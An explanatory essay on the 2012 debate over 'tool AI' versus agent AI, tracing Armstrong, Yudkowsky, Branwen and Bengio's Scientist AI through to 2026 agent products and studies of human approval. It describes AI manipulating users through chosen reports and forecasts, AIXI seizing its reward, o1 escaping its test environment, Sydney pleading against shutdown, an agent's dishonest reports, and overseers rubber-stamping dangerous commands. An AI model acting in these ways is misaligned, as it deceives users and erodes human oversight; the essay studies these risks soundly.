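Armstrong thought real plans would be much harder to judge. A plan might consist of running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and sending an email to a politician, or just typing a long series of commands. Nobody could tell from the steps whether it ended in a cure or a massacre, so people would depend on the tool's summary. The tool would then need a rule for what makes a summary good. If the rule was that people in the future would agree with the summary, the best-scoring plan might be one that altered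 their minds until they agreed. He concluded that the summary criteria "take the place" of the Friendly utility function.

Armstrong argued that people could not find a good rule by the tool method either. They could ask for several summaries of a plan and compare them, but they would not know which was accurate unless they understood the plan. They could train the tool on toy problems, but that would not guarantee that it worked for plans affecting the whole future of humanity. The best he could suggest was spot checks.

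Armstrong also argued that a tool would favour plans that nobody could stop, or that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. If a plan began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would become suspicious and stop, so it would be a poor way to achieve anything and the tool would not propose it. The tool would also favour plans that used the AI itself, since a superintelligent AI is a valuable resource. Armstrong judged a tool to be slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and considered an oracle the more sensible compromise.

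This second argument depends on what the tool scores, as some of his commenters saw. The score could measure how high *P* would be if people carried out the plan, or how high *P* would be if people saw the report and reacted to it. With the first score, the program searches over plans, so if asked for a sturdy bridge, it looks for the design that would make the best one. With the second, it searches over messages and looks for the document most likely to result in a bridge, which means it would choose a persuasive document over an honest one.

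A program that searches over messages is an agent that can act only through a screen, so Armstrong's warning about seductive plans fully applies to it. Karnofsky described a program that searches over plans. As one commenter put it, such a tool only has to report correctly which plans would give the highest *P*. Karnofsky's distinction is therefore sound on this point, provided that the designers really build the kind he described. But it does not answer Armstrong's first argument. Even a program that isn't designed to persuade anyone has to leave nearly everything out of a summary, and it may leave out what matters.

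Another commenter proposed a tool that would avoid both difficulties, a machine that proves mathematical theorems as fast as possible. It would know only a set of axioms, the statement to prove, its own code and an idealised computer, and it would reset after each problem. It could not manipulate people because it would not know they existed. The reply was that such a machine would become really useful only when given knowledge of physics, and potentially dangerous when given knowledge of the earth and its people. The advice Karnofsky wanted, on matters such as curing diseases, requires both kinds of knowledge.

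### Yudkowsky on the planner

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky criticized Karnofsky's 2011 program, which he called a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He began with its loop through all possible actions.

No real planner can complete such a loop, because the number of plans multiplies with every step. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10 to the power 20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Yudkowsky said he would begin building a program like Google Maps with A* ("A star"), a standard method of finding a path through a network. For each partial route, A* adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the method finds the shortest route.

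When A* is too slow, a programmer can multiply the estimate by a factor such as 1.5. The search then tends to finish sooner, but it guarantees only that the route takes at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest one. If the fastest journey takes 60 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 90 minutes, depending on the details of the search.

For harder problems, nobody has a good estimate to start from. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where people cannot tell by looking at two positions how many moves separate them. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer, even though everybody knows exactly what each move does. An AGI would have to plan in a world it could predict far less well. Its answer would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on whichever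 plans its search could easily generate.

The Rubik's Cube example also counted against Karnofsky's idea of running the human method of prediction on faster hardware. People cannot solve a cube in 20 moves by natural planning ability. They had to study the puzzle's structure and invent a new algorithm, so a tool meant to outperform humans would have to do original research and write its own programs. One reader commented that a system that generates ideas and runs new programs as experiments seems both much more effective and potentially much riskier than a chess program with a fixed search method.

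After this reply, the 2011 loop could not be treated as a design for an AGI, and Karnofsky did not treat it as one. The reply weakened the distinction between tools and agents less, because an agent needs the same imperfect search and acts on the result without showing it to anyone. A person who reviews a tool's plan cannot recover the better plans that the search missed, but may still notice that the plan is bad.

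### Why an explanation is also a choice

Yudkowsky counted four parts of the program that were still "magical", meaning only that no one had said how they worked. The program had to understand what the user wanted, model the world, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain it to the user. Karnofsky had thought that only prediction was beyond existing abilities.

The fourth part matters most for safety, because approval from someone who does not understand the plan is worth little. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, its users may be unable to check for themselves even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. Yudkowsky supposed that after taking a dozen answers on faith, users would add a requirement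 that plans be understandable. The program would then have to model the user as well as the world, and choose explanations by their effect on what the user believes.

He borrowed an example of what could go wrong from a LessWrong reader called Viliam_Bur. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the user will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The user commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

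The example works because a forecast can change what it describes. Suppose that hearing "99% chance of death" would make death 99% likely, and that hearing "1%" would make it 1% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a rule that rewards only accuracy gives no reason to prefer the second. In Viliam_Bur's example, the forecast that leads to death is preferred because of its low cost. Other rules fail differently. One that rewards good outcomes will favour a false statement whenever it leads people to do what scores well, and one that rewards the user's happiness will favour persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky wanted to show that nobody had yet turned the English phrase "Just make suggestions" into a safe algorithm, and did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

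All these failures occur in a program that chooses its words by predicting their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's program first chooses a plan, then passes it to a separate reporting routine, and readers objected at the time that somebody would have to program the manipulative behaviour specially. The dispute is therefore about whether a reporting routine without any goal could explain a plan that no human would have thought of. Such a routine works for Google Maps because its programmers decided in advance to show a route as a line on a map. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply observed that an AGI would have to explain plans on any subject. Its programmers could not design a display for each, so the machine would have to work out what its users would find useful, and someone would have to define "useful" for it.

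This was the strongest part of Yudkowsky's reply. It shows that the tool's safety depends on a component that Karnofsky had described only by comparing it to a map, though it does not prove that a goalless explanation is impossible.

### Oranges, bananas and the experts who had not thought of it

Karnofsky believed that SI's work would be largely irrelevant to the first AGI if it was a tool. Tallinn had argued in his emails with Karnofsky that safety research would still help the developers of such a tool, and Yudkowsky emphatically rejected Karnofsky's claim. He compared it to supposing that someone who uses machine learning to increase an orange company's sales could not do the same for a banana company. He argued that although agents and tools look different from the outside, both need a predictive model of the world, and the designers of both have to find "the user" within a model the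 AI has created. If the AI did not rewrite itself, one group of problems would disappear, and he would put less weight on hiring people with experience in the mathematics of self-reference. Apart from that, he would look for almost the same team.

Yudkowsky had in mind the skill of reading a mathematical definition and seeing what a machine built to it would do. Someone with this skill can see from AIXI's equations that it would try to seize control of its reward signal. They can also see that AIXI treats itself as separate from its surroundings, and so might drop an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently precise specification of a tool would go wrong. He wanted a neutral judge because, in his experience, inventors shown such a flaw usually say they meant something else.

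He named Hutter as a rare exception who, after talking to SI's staff, had supposedly accepted that AIXI would kill its users. A reader wrote to Hutter, who denied having said this. Whether he had once agreed remained in dispute. Another reader pointed out that Hutter had discussed the underlying problem in his book. The dispute does not affect the mathematics, but it was awkward because the passage was about the need for precision.

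The overlap in skills is plausible, and it weakens Karnofsky's case against having any specialists in AI safety, but it does not show that SI was the right employer for them. Yudkowsky came close to treating the two issues as one when he compared the specialists to charity evaluators, whom some donors also regard as needless overhead. Karnofsky could accept the comparison and still ask for evidence that SI's team had the skills.

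Yudkowsky replied to the charge of neglect by saying that tool AI had not been the obvious answer to anyone else. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not proposed it. Neither had I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, or the novelists Vernor Vinge and Isaac Asimov. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. Ray Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that valued a certain kind of complexity. Ben Goertzel and others had told SI that some other solution was obvious. Yudkowsky wrote that neither Demis Hassabis nor Google's Moshe Looks, who were both leading AGI projects at the time, thought tool AI was the obvious answer.

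He also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move without a person approving each step. People notice the programs that communicate with them and overlook the rest. This was a good correction to Karnofsky's claim about software in general. One reader argued that these examples were not the dangerous kind of agent either, since they follow narrow rules and do not make their own plans.

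Karnofsky complained that SI gave no public argument for a premise of its own case, namely that an AGI would have a central utility function and act on it. The list of people who had also overlooked the alternative, tool AI, does not supply that argument. It answers a different accusation, that SI had missed something everyone could see. A reader also replied that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, two well-known AI researchers, both considered tool AI the most likely outcome, so the idea was not quite as rare as the list implied.

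### AIXI as a test case

Karnofsky thought the debate lacked formal precision. He admitted he had supplied little of it himself, though he felt the burden was on SI. He used AIXI to explain what he meant by a tool, because Hutter had defined it exactly. In his four-stage proposal for developing AIXI by experiment, people would adjust the utility function until the policy the program displayed looked safe. Fixed algorithms with no utility function would print the policy and answer questions about its effects, and the program would contain no code for carrying out the policy.

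Karnofsky's simplest safeguard is a "fixed" printing routine, which does not calculate how its words will affect the reader.

Yudkowsky's main objection, that AIXI's goals can refer only to the data it receives, follows from how AIXI makes decisions. AIXI weights the programs that could have produced its data so far by their length. A program of *n* bits gets the weight 2 to the power −*n*, so one ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest weighted total of future reward, and the reward is a number in the data. "Cure this patient" refers to something outside the data, so adjusting the utility function would only produce another goal about the data.

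Yudkowsky also objected that no one could read the results. The programs inside AIXI might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or as something no human has thought of, and its final prediction may combine many of these programs. Its plans are only sequences of output signals. Yudkowsky granted that people might one day build a planner whose reasoning a fixed routine could translate, but he expected this to be hard, and he thought such translation was impossible for AIXI.

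Even answering a question about a plan's effects requires a judgement of value. Every action has more consequences than users could ever read through, so a useful answer mentions only the ones that people care about. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program's model of what people value leaves out music, it may describe both plans in the same words. It might also describe another plan as freeing a great deal of computer storage, without mentioning that the plan does so by erasing everybody's music.

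One commenter thought Karnofsky had trusted Yudkowsky's expertise too readily. The hypotheses inside AIXI are computer programs, so its operators could sample them, read them and see which futures they predict. The programs would be obscure because AIXI favours short ones, but they would not be deliberately incomprehensible. If the input included the whole of Wikipedia, the operators could read likely future versions of Wikipedia. This suggests that "impossible" was too strong. Nobody in the thread resolved another reader's question of whether such a system would treat its own printed output as an action with effects on the world. If it did, it would be an agent of the oracle kind. If it did not, it was unclear what the programs in its model would be predicting, since they take actions as inputs.

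### Ordinary software and "reference class tennis"

Karnofsky replied that he had meant AIXI only as a precise example, not as a promising path. He accepted that both difficulties sounded severe in the abstract, but said that programmers had repeatedly overcome them. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works from limited data and whose internal calculations would mean nothing to him. It still makes good predictions about real roads and presents them through an interface he can follow. Its developers built something, looked at what it did and improved it, without first proving it safe and useful. This approach seemed to him both faster and safer, and he asked why that should cease to be true for AGI.

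Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He gave the harder example of the winning entry in a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. He added that programmers do not arrive at AI by making an ordinary program more and more general, although inexperienced ones often believe they can. He planned to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to cause perhaps 30% of all the trouble and thought his plans might fail because of it.

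Yudkowsky also objected to arguing by comparison at all. A "reference class" is the group of past cases that someone uses to predict a new one, and he called the exchange of rival groups "reference class tennis". Karnofsky compared AGI to software that gives advice. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the farming and industrial revolutions, and Kurzweil to technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. Each comparison gave a different forecast, and an outsider could not tell from the comparisons which to believe. Yudkowsky preferred to discuss what a particular design would do, as he did with Bostrom, who was more favourable to oracles than he was.

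When readers pressed him, he named three signs of the game: there are many possible classes and each player has a favourite, the new thing is less like the old cases than they are like one another, and the player uses the comparison to shut down discussion. He found the first obvious in Karnofsky's case, thought the second was open to dispute, and saw only slight and forgivable traces of the third. One commenter complained that the game's name could be used to dismiss relevant evidence.

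Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a different method from ordinary software, but he could not see what SI thought the differences were, or why they favoured proof before a program is run rather than building the program and inspecting it. He guessed that the team behind the Netflix entry had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations, and he asked for examples of existing algorithms that people could not have developed by the tool method. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, which show that engineers verify code with great care when a failure would be disastrous. Other readers noted that NASA could also test its software in simulation and had years of practical experience with it, so the shuttle software relied on feedback as well as proof.

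### Karnofsky's summary of the debate

Karnofsky later summed up the argument in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply. He attributed the disagreement over whether tools were feasible, safe and useful to different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and he saw no clear way to resolve it. He did not concede that the idea of a tool was incoherent or just another name for an oracle, but he admitted that his ability to formalise it was limited. He referred readers to comments by a user called jsalvatier for a better attempt. Those comments were under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a separate discussion post on this part of his critique.

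He treated the points about shared expertise and full-time specialists as arguments for funding SI even if tools were the best approach. If AGI came from normal software development, he wrote, its safety would depend largely on how competent and careful the developers were, and it was unclear what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add. SI might still do good by raising awareness or by building an AGI itself, but he would then judge it more by how impressive the organisation and its staff were overall.

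Karnofsky agreed that SI could not be expected to answer every criticism in advance, but he thought it should have anticipated the stronger ones. A commenter found this unreasonable, since Karnofsky seemed to be the first to distinguish tools from oracles, and SI's other critics had not thought of it either. Others said that agents would be more powerful because they would not have to wait for people. Karnofsky replied that the tool method would probably produce a capable AGI sooner. If it did not, he thought SI's work on Friendliness theory would probably be of little value anyway.

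By then, both men had said that they could not define the central idea. Karnofsky had no specification for a routine that could report informatively on any plan without taking into account the report's effect on the reader. Yudkowsky explained why AIXI could not be the tool Karnofsky wanted, but added that he did not know how to describe one formally himself. In his June reply, he had also mentioned a long effort to state exactly what people gain, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion. That gain is what makes a tool safer than an agent, and he had not made much progress on defining it.

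## Has AI developed as tools or as agents?

Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI was also a forecast that can be compared with what companies have built since. He believed that an AGI could run as a tool, that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and that a tool would have no reason to mislead its users. Some of these claims could be true and others false, because a company that could sell an AI that only advises may prefer to sell one that acts, and an AI that only advises may still give dishonest advice.

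Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default because nearly all the software of his day could run as one, even as it overtook people in new domains. He acknowledged that some paths to AGI might not allow a tool mode, such as copying a human mind into a computer and enhancing it as a "black box". But he thought most of those paths would not allow for Friendliness theory either. He asked which path would let programmers design a utility function by hand but prevent them from replacing the instruction to act with one to communicate.

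The leading AI companies train large language models, which produce text, rather than designing utility functions by hand. A model works as a tool when a person reads the text, but if another program runs the text as commands and returns the results to the model, the two together form an agent. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI can run as a tool, at least for the systems that exist so far. But developers can just as easily turn such a tool into an agent, and whether they do depends on what they gain.

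### Why developers turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the fullest argument against Karnofsky's view that AI would develop as tools by default. Branwen, an independent writer, argued that agents would be worth more to their users than tools and would become more intelligent.

People ask for advice because they want to get something done. A driver who consults Google Maps wants to arrive, and would be happier still if the car drove itself. Software that only advises always leaves some of the work to the user, so a competitor can offer to do that work too. Yudkowsky suggested in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that most software acts without asking because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

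Branwen used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show why this pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each account for half the time a decision takes. If the program becomes *s* times faster and the supervisor does not, a decision takes 0.5 + 0.5/*s* of the original time, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as before. Removing the supervisor at the start would have doubled the speed. Once the program is ten times faster, a decision takes 0.55 of the original time. The supervisor accounts for 0.5 and the program for 0.05, so removing the supervisor makes trading eleven times faster.

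A supervisor can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

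His argument about learning starts from the fact that a program can learn much more from some data than from others. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose its own examples, it can test the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the point, and repeat. Ten examples are then enough, because halving the line ten times leaves a segment 1/1,024 long.

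Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed collection of data. A million random movements of a robot arm might not include one successful grip for a program to learn from. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, observe the result and improve its next attempt. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional level to beyond any human player.

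Branwen added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, and so perform as well as a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof concerns only the agent's ability, not whether anyone could trust it to make that choice well.

The argument about learning is weaker than the one about value, because Branwen counts many things as actions. They include choosing which part of an image to examine closely, which examples to train on and how large a correction to make after an error. A program can make all these choices and still hand its final answer to a person. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. Branwen therefore gives good reasons to train a tool the way one trains an agent, but not to let it act in the world.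 K. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* Branwen lists as further reading, argued that tools for narrow domains would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### How the forecast looked in 2023

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side had been right. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI was far more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted but also "extremely non-agentic". Addison was tempted to call the result a draw. After rereading the 2012 post, however, Addison thought Karnofsky had mostly argued that AI need not be an agent, which seemed to describe the world of 2023.

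Addison had expected so much general ability to require agency. The models' having that ability without agency counts against Branwen's argument about learning, since they had acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text.

Another commenter, Habryka, doubted that the models were so passive, because they learn to predict people, who are agents, and because many users had talked to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison answered that evaluators had still needed to coax GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, into doing things that even a rudimentary agent should have done on its own. A third commenter, RobertM, considered the distinction irrelevant to safety. If an AI can make better plans than people for changing the world, he argued, it hardly matters whether its developers give it the means to act, because people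 on the internet will quickly do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought that AI was plainly heading towards agents, and that people would have to coordinate to prevent it. He said he would be proved wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to carry out long series of actions on their own or learn as they went along, and this was not because of deliberate restraint.

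Commenting on a copy of the question on LessWrong, one reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another observed that GPT-4 interpreted most requests with decent common sense. This supported Karnofsky on a smaller point, because Yudkowsky had listed understanding requests among the parts of the 2011 program that nobody knew how to build.

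### The agents of 2026

Addison's description no longer fits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. The newer estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

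METR's researchers updated their measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, although they still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement. To finish such a task, a model has to write code, run it, look at the errors and try again many times, so it cannot just display one plan for approval. Kokotajlo's five years end in 2028, but these systems already do what he said they would be unable to do if he was wrong.

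Companies also sell agents to the general public. OpenAI launched an assistant called Dots in September 2026, at first for people who paid $100 a month, and opened it to subscribers who pay $20 on 2 December (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. It competes with Meta's Muse and an agent from a start-up called Instinct. Dots uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI said that more efficient models had allowed it to lower the minimum price.

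Meta's plan to make money from Muse illustrates Branwen's economic argument. Muse is free, and Meta intends to take a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so the company would earn nothing from good advice that a user acts on elsewhere.

Karnofsky's forecast that AI would by default be developed as tools was therefore right for about a decade and then failed. The agents of 2026 come mostly from companies with safety teams and paying customers, not from the reckless builders he worried about in 2012.

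*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense. It also makes the stronger claim that developers could not keep their AIs as docile tools if they wanted to, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This is evidence that a system with some power to act may use it in ways its developers did not intend. But o1 could already run commands, so the example does not show that training alone would turn a system that only answers questions into an agent.

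### What human approval amounts to

Many agents still ask before they act, and when they do, they work much like Karnofsky's tool. The same product can therefore be an adviser in one task and an agent in another. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an assistant notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only "once you approve". The journalist Casey Newton had his assistant decline an invitation to a radio show that clashed with his schedule, and it also drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions.

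Approval protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask before running many of its commands. Most of the commands were probably safe, so users may have read them and still approved them. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

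The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because its automated check lets the agent work longer without interruption. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading, and it fits Branwen's prediction that supervisors would become rubber stamps. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

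Another figure on the same page is more encouraging for Karnofsky. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Reviewing a plan is also closer to what Karnofsky had in mind than approving one command after another. Users evidently think about plans, but they may reject one only because they want something different, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

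People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code and found that experienced users let it work alone for longer but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This resembles the gradual handover that Karnofsky recommended in 2012, except that an interruption may come after a harmful action.

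### Can an AI that only answers still mislead?

Karnofsky's claim that a tool would not mislead anyone depended on the tool having a separate routine for reporting results. In today's language models, the same network works out the answer and words the report, and training shapes both.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this training can produce dishonesty. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which includes lies and mistakes. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters like. If a rater cannot tell a pleasing falsehood from the truth, the training may reward the falsehood. This can happen even if the model cannot send an email or spend money, so taking away its power to act does not remove the problem.

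OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was dishonest in its reports to users. Karnofsky had expected reporting to be the trustworthy step, but he was writing about tools and Astra was an agent, so its failure does not refute his claim. He had also expected a tool to show people its reasoning transparently, but the reasoning that today's models write out is not a reliable guide to how they reach their answers.

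### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has revived the idea of an AI that does not act. He and his colleagues call their proposal "Scientist AI". They argue that an AI becomes dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates the chance of rain from past weather has no such preference. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its affordances would be limited to answering questions.

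The system has two parts. A "world model" proposes theories about what causes the things it observes, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. To answer one, the system would work as follows:

1. The world model weights each theory by how well it explains the data and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, much as in AIXI.
2. A user supplies a question and a possible answer.
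3. The inference machine estimates how probable the answer is under each theory, and averages these probabilities according to the weights.
4. It reports the average.

In practice there are too many theories to list, so a neural network would be trained to approximate the average. Scientist AI only estimates how likely a statement is to be true, whereas AIXI and Karnofsky's tool search for the best action.

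Averaging matters most when the system checks whether an action is safe. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and an action is harmless under the first but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster under the second. The average risk is 5%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% stops the action. A system that had settled on the first theory would have allowed it. But if the second theory takes ten more bits to describe and explains the data no better, its weight falls to about 1 in 1,000. The average risk is then about 0.01%, and the guardrail allows the action. The guardrail's decision therefore depends a good deal on the language in which the system writes its theories, and Bengio and colleagues regard the choice of language as an important question.

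The design answers some of the objections from 2012. Bengio and colleagues would address Yudkowsky's worry about self-fulfilling forecasts by having the system predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it does not exist or has no influence. The system then couldn't make its forecasts more accurate by changing what people do, but they may be wrong in the real world, where people read them. Giving its output as a probability also leaves little room for persuasive wording, because each question has only one correct answer according to the world model.

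Explanation is again a problem when people want more than a number. The system would summarise its reasons, and people or another AI could question each step in more depth. As Armstrong objected, a summary may leave out what matters, although further questions give users a better chance of finding it. Someone also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues would have the system consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and reject an action that is dangerous under some of them. This is more cautious than trusting a single definition, but a vaguer rule makes the guardrail stricter.

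Nobody has yet shown that the full design works at scale. Researchers have tried the methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. The answers are guaranteed to approach the correct probabilities only as computing power grows without limit. In the short term, the group plans to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, which offers weaker assurances because such models are trained with methods the group distrusts.

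Bengio and colleagues also concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it what to do next and carry out the answers, like the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. As defences, they propose a second copy of the system that refuses dangerous questions, security around its use, and laws.

Branwen's economic argument applies to Scientist AI as much as to Google Maps, since a company that only sells answers leaves its customers to act on them. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours agents and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits. If Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, however, it would not have to compete with agents. It would replace the human who approves their actions, and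 could do so without slowing the agents to human speed. Bengio and colleagues say that, for this to work, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

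## Did the institute's case depend on one unlikely future?

Karnofsky's forecast about tools concerned the form the first AGI would take. His third objection was that the Singularity Institute's (SI's) theory would more likely become irrelevant before anyone built an AGI. In 2012 he called the institute's scenario "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". A conjunctive scenario requires several separate claims to all be true, so each added claim lowers its probability.

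Karnofsky pointed out that computers already far surpassed people at some tasks, and that the list of such tasks kept growing. He argued that Friendliness theory would matter only if this gradual expansion gave way to a "discrete jump" to a machine better than people at everything, and if theory written in advance still applied to that machine. He thought the jump was unlikely and knew of no public argument for it.

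### How a theory could become irrelevant

Specialised AI might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 no longer addressed its problems. Or it might give researchers far better tools for thinking about AGI, and they would quickly surpass the institute's earlier work. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had suggested that a "philosopher AI", superhuman only at philosophy, could soon make SI's existing work obsolete. He thought an AI for social science might show that Friendliness theory would have almost no effect on what the eventual developers of AGI did. He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, a person working with a computer would surpass human ability before a computer did so alone.

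Karnofsky argued that even if the jump came, ordinary software development might already have made the machine friendly. As he understood it, IBM's programmers could judge Watson's intelligence only by comparing its answers with a well-informed person's, and the only way to judge Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was by whether it helped people. In practice, he wrote, "intelligent" often means "prone to take actions that seem all-around 'good' to the programmer".

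Karnofsky saw an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. His first objection gave a separate 90% estimate for the chance of disaster if somebody launched an AGI with a supposedly Friendly goal. Someone who held both views would give the institute's plan less than a 10% chance of mattering and less than a 10% chance of working if it did matter, or under 1% overall. This explains how Karnofsky could call the approach dangerous and still expect it to have no effect.

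Amodei had similar doubts. In a 2011 phone call, he said the leading possibility in his mind was that the concepts of Friendly and Unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what happened. By the end of his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky thought it very possible that the whole framework was wrong, for reasons nobody could yet foresee.

### What the arithmetic can settle

An argument that needs only one of several unlikely things to happen can be stronger than one that needs several likely claims to all be true. Suppose a case depends on six independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Now suppose a danger could arise by any of three independent routes, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

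Another critic applied this reasoning to the institute in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*. The post listed premises that all had to be true for the institute to be a worthwhile charity, and concluded that the case was "strongly conjunctive".

But the multiplication is easy to misuse. Each percentage has to be the probability of a claim given that the earlier claims are true. If the first of the six claims has a 70% chance of being true, and its truth raises the chance of each of the others to 90%, the chance that all six are true is about 41% instead of 12%. Routes can also overlap. If the three 20% routes depend on the same event and always occur together, the chance that at least one occurs is still 20%.

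The number of "ands" in a prediction also depends on how it is worded. Tallinn turned the objection on Karnofsky's own forecast that the first AGI would be like Google Maps, which Tallinn considered unlikely by a "too many ANDs" rule alone. In their recorded exchange, Karnofsky answered that anyone can rephrase a prediction so that it sounds like the product of indefinitely many claims. A commenter in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, on LessWrong, made the same point with De Morgan's law, a rule of logic. "The theory will matter" is equivalent to "the theory will escape every way of becoming irrelevant", so each alternative way for the theory to become irrelevant adds a requirement for it to matter.

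Karnofsky's own estimate can be tested in this way. He had named three ways for the theory to become irrelevant: a transformed world, better tools, and friendliness as a by-product of ordinary development. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 54% to give a combined probability of 90%, which is a lot to claim for each. The estimate is easier to accept if there are many other ways, and Karnofsky did believe that the most likely futures were "the ones we haven't thought of", but nobody can check the probability of ways that haven't been specified.

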